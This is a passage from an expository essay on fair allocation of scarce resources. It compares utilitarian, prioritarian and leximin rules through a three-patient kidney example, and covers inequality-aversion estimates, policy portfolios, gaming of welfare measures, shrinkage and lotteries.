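Adding six years leaves A's gain at two years, so it cannot affect the utilitarian choice. Multiplying by eight raises the apparent gain to 16 years, so the utilitarian rule gives A a kidney by mistake. At e = 1 the allocator compares proportional gains, which multiplication doesn't change. Leximin goes wrong in both cases, because both errors make A look less badly off. Measuring the wrong variable can therefore make leximin fail to protect the person it is meant to protect, just as a proxy means test can overlook a destitute family whose house has a good roof.

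Sometimes the designers choose the distortion themselves, as with the five-year horizon of the British liver score.

### The wrong inequality-aversion parameter

A designer with perfect measurements could still choose a bad value of e, because survey estimates of inequality aversion differ widely. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimates it in the United Kingdom at between 0.44 in the poorest households and 0.54 in the richest, whereas the English health survey described earlier gave 10.95.

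The 2026 study illustrates the effect with two policies that cost the same. One moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3, and the other moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. The study's estimates give a gain at level 2 about twice the weight of a gain at level 8, so the first policy scores higher, with 100,000 points to 75,000. The Atkinson formula also ranks the first policy higher if e is above about 0.33. All the income groups' estimates are above that, so a government would choose the first policy whichever group's estimate it used. An error in e changes a decision only if it moves e across such a threshold.

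A single value of e may also be too simple. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) describes rules whose priority for the worst-off changes with the general level of welfare. One version becomes more utilitarian as conditions get worse, like the crisis standards that intensive care units adopt when they run out of capacity. Another gives the worst-off more weight when overall welfare falls. A value estimated in ordinary times could therefore be wrong in an emergency, and people may disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

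Another approach is to infer the parameter e from an official's past decisions. If an official chose to give two people 4 each rather than 2 and 9, e must be above about 1.2 under the Atkinson formula. If the same official prefers 3 and 20 to 4 each, e must be below about 3.4. Further choices can narrow the range.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) analyses how many such choices are needed. If each person's weight is already known, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. If the weights are unknown too, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. If the official gets 20% of the recorded choices wrong, the bound on the number needed is about 2.8 times as high, and if 40% are wrong, it is 25 times as high.

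Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from an American food charity. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff valued different ways of allocating donated food. Pardeshi and colleagues used these values and a preset parameter to generate artificial decisions, then tried to recover the parameter from those decisions. The estimates were less reliable when the parameter was closer to maximin, possibly because changing it there has less effect on how well the model fits the decisions. The kidney example has the same problem, since e = 2 and e = 10 both give the kidneys to A and B.

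The method also assumes that the welfare numbers are correct, which Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If a caseworker overrides a family's score because the score omits a serious illness, the method could treat the override as evidence that the caseworker has an unusual view about inequality. Learning from decisions is therefore safer after someone has checked the welfare measure.

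### Policies that suit many parameters

An institution that can't agree on e could instead look for a small set of policies that contains a good option for every value. To compare policies fairly across values, researchers convert each outcome into the equal level that would be just as good. This is the average level under the utilitarian rule and the lowest level under maximin. For the three kidney patients, the table shows each option's equal level as a share of the best one available:

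| Kidneys go to | Utilitarian | e = 1 | e = 2 | Maximin | Lowest share at any e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 66% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| A and C | 77% | 95% | 90% | 100% | 77% |
| B and C | 100% | 100% | 51% | 33% | 33% |

For any value of e, the best option is to give the kidneys either to A and B or to B and C, so a committee that has settled on e need only consider those two. If it must choose before settling on e, giving them to A and C is the safest option, because it always achieves at least 77% of the best attainable level, although it is not the best option for any value of e. A choice that protects the committee against using the wrong value may therefore be one that nobody with a definite view of e would make.

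*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) builds such sets of policies, called portfolios, for systems that make repeated decisions. Its method first finds the best policy near maximin. It then lowers e until that policy might fall short of the required share of the best attainable level, adds the best policy for the new value, and repeats this down to the utilitarian rule. With 12 groups and a required share of 90%, it can start at an e of about 25, because the best policy at that value also meets the required share at every higher one.

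One test of this involved ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health information to mothers by automated voice message. Health workers can telephone only some of the mothers each week, and different policies favour different age and education groups. A single policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best attainable level for every value of e, and a set of two policies raised this to 98.2%. In a simulated natural disaster with 12 groups of neighbourhoods, one policy guaranteed only 70.6%, while a set of four guaranteed 99.8%.

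These figures compare policies only with others from a fixed set that the researchers had already trained, and they don't show who gains. The study shows three policies for the health programme that treat age and education groups quite differently, so officials still have to decide whom to favour. Because welfare is measured by group, a policy that is almost ideal for the worst-off group may neglect the worst-off mother.

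Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, apply the idea to choosing locations for facilities such as pharmacies. In one example, three groups share a single facility. Minimising total travel gives the groups average distances of 0.21, 0.89 and 0.51. Minimising the largest group average gives 0.46, 0.54 and 0.55, but raises the average over all clients from 0.35 to 0.48. They prove that the number of sites needed to come close to the best result for every objective between these two grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

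They also let profitable pharmacies subsidise unprofitable ones in neglected areas, up to a limit that a planner sets. Their map of Mississippi shows the need for this. Majority-Black neighbourhoods make up 35% of the total but 61% of those with poor access to a pharmacy.

The value of e sometimes makes no difference. Chang and colleagues show that if all the plans in a kidney-exchange lottery serve the same number of patients, the same lottery is optimal under every concave fairness objective, including all the prioritarian ones. An institution should check whether any of its decisions depend on e before debating what e should be.

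### Gaming the measure

People also have reasons to distort a measure. Suppose patient C, who would live 6 years without a transplant, persuades a doctor to record half a year. Leximin now gives the kidneys to A and C instead of A and B. C gains 14 years from the lie and B loses 10, although B told the truth and was worse off than C.

A utilitarian allocator is vulnerable to the same lie, because understating how long C would live untreated raises C's apparent gain from 14 years to 19.5. It is also vulnerable to exaggerated claims about life after the transplant, which would not have helped C under leximin. Under prioritarian rules, halving a person's reported level doubles the weight on their next unit if e = 1 and quadruples it if e = 2. People therefore gain more from appearing badly off when the rule gives stronger priority to the worst-off.

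People can also lower their score without lying, for example by turning down work or putting off treatment. An audit would find nothing false, because they really would be worse off. Maximin creates this incentive whenever people can lower their own score and the resource is worth more to them than what they give up to get it.

Claims are easier to check under some allocation rules than others. A leximin allocator can focus its checks on the people who report the lowest levels, and officials can often verify a person's present income or illness. A greatest-gain allocator has to check how a person would fare both with and without the good, and only one of these outcomes will ever happen. How much people gain by exaggerating depends on the system's design. They gain nothing on a shared network link, but a volunteer for a citizens' assembly can greatly improve their chances of selection by pretending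 to belong to a rare group.

### Maximin over people and over measures

Maximin over people protects whoever is worst off according to one welfare measure. It doesn't protect against errors in that measure, though designers who don't trust it may feel that maximin is the cautious choice. Protecting against those errors requires comparing how each allocation performs under several possible measures.

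The two are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same mathematics. Cousins recasts Rawls's veil of ignorance as a game in which a designer creates a society and an opponent then chooses which member the designer will become. If the opponent can choose anyone, the designer should maximise the lowest level. If the opponent must pick a person at random with equal chances, the designer should maximise the average, as the utilitarian rule does.

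Partly restricting the opponent produces rules in between. Suppose each person's chance of being chosen must be at least a fraction γ of an equal chance. The designer then maximises

γ × average level + (1 − γ) × lowest level

For the three kidney patients, this selects B and C if γ is above 3/7, and A and C if it is below. If the opponent must instead use a fixed set of unequal chances but can choose who gets each one, the opponent gives the largest chance to the worst-off person. This produces rules based on rank, like Buchak's.

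Cousins stresses that fairness and caution about uncertainty are related but not the same, since axioms about fairness can lead to these rules without any opponent. The difference becomes clear if we apply maximin to two survival forecasts. Suppose the first forecast is the one used so far, while the second predicts that C would live only 7 years with a transplant instead of 20:

| Kidneys go to | Total years, first forecast | Total years, second forecast | Lower total |
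|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| A and C | 27 | 14 | 14 |
| B and C | 35 | 22 | 22 |

A utilitarian who wants the highest total in the worse case would give the kidneys to A and B, because C's forecast is doubtful. Leximin also favours A and B, but because A is badly off. A utilitarian who thought the two forecasts equally likely would compare the average totals and still choose B and C.

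Caution about the measure can also work against the worst-off. Suppose the second forecast instead predicts that a transplant would not extend A's life at all. A leximin allocator that prepares for the worse forecast would give the kidneys to B and C, because A might have only one year with or without a transplant. A designer can combine maximin over measures with any of the allocation rules, so doubt about the measure is not in itself a reason to prioritise the worst-off.

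Maximin over measures gives a far-fetched forecast the same influence as a likely one, and someone has to decide which forecasts to include. The measures also need a common scale, because an allocator cannot directly compare 23 years with 60 points on a hardship index. It can compare each result with the best attainable on the same measure, which is the same comparison used for portfolios across different values of e.

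### Bands, shrinkage and lotteries

One remedy for noise is to stop ranking people by small differences. An agency could sort applicants into bands and treat everyone in the lowest band alike, or compare the averages of groups. If individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5, the average of 50 people's errors has a standard deviation of about 0.7. But averages hide badly off individuals, and errors that affect a whole group don't cancel out. With bands, a tiny error can still matter for someone near a boundary. Bands work best as a first step, followed by a more careful assessment of everyone in or near the lowest one.

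A second remedy is shrinkage, which moves each reading towards the average according to how unreliable it is:

estimate = average + reliability × (reading − average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between people. The lower a reading's reliability, the closer the estimate moves to the average. Suppose the average is 50 and true levels have a standard deviation of 5. One person has a reading of 34 with a standard error of 10, which gives a reliability of 0.2 and an estimate of 46.8. Another has a reading of 38 with a standard error of 2.5, which gives a reliability of 0.8 and an estimate of 40.4. The second person therefore has the higher reading but the lower estimate, and now comes first in priority.

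Shrinkage corrects exaggerated forecasts of gain, so it helps utilitarians more than it helps maximin. If all readings are equally reliable, it leaves their order unchanged, and leximin still ranks the same person as worst off. It can also understate hardship. With 1,000 people and an error of 5, the lowest raw reading would be about 27 on average, the lowest true level about 34 and the lowest shrunken estimate about 39. People with unreliable records, who may include some of the worst-off, lose priority because the allocator knows little about them. The allocator should therefore collect better data on people with low but unreliable readings before it turns them away.

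The third remedy is to hold a lottery when the measure cannot separate people reliably. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from John Broome's view that people with a claim to a good deserve a chance of getting it, and that a stronger claim deserves a larger chance. If two patients have survival chances of 51% and 49%, always choosing the first gives the second patient's claim no weight. But a lottery seems wrong when the chances are 99% and 1%. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose partial lotteries, which give some places to the strongest claimants and allocate the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off.

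Researchers tested the effect of allocating some places by lottery, using records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, 44% of whom remained out of work for at least a year. The aim was to give support to the quarter of them most at risk of long-term unemployment. When places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, an average of 63.3% of those selected did stay unemployed for that long, across three types of model. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this rate by only 0.8%.

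Jain and colleagues based a more targeted lottery on disagreement between models. They trained 11 versions of each model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all the versions selected got a place, and everyone else's chance depended on how many versions selected them. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into a lottery and lowered the success rate only from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery of the same size near the cut-off lowered it to 63.7%. A lottery among people with unusual records generally lowered the success rate slightly more than one near the cut-off.

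Institutions that score people similarly are also less likely to all reject the same person if they use lotteries. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, adding enough randomness to lose 2% of the expected benefit reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%. Lotteries make lying less rewarding near the cut-off, because a small lie improves a person's chances instead of guaranteeing them a place.

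Strict leximin always favours the person with less, even when the difference is slight, but applying it requires knowing who has less. When the difference between two measurements is well within the margin of error, a lottery gives up little of the protection that leximin can actually provide. However, a lottery works poorly when the system measures the wrong variable. A lottery among patients near the 97th percentile of predicted health costs would have given some overlooked Black patients a chance of extra care, but those with scores far below the cut-off would still have had no chance.
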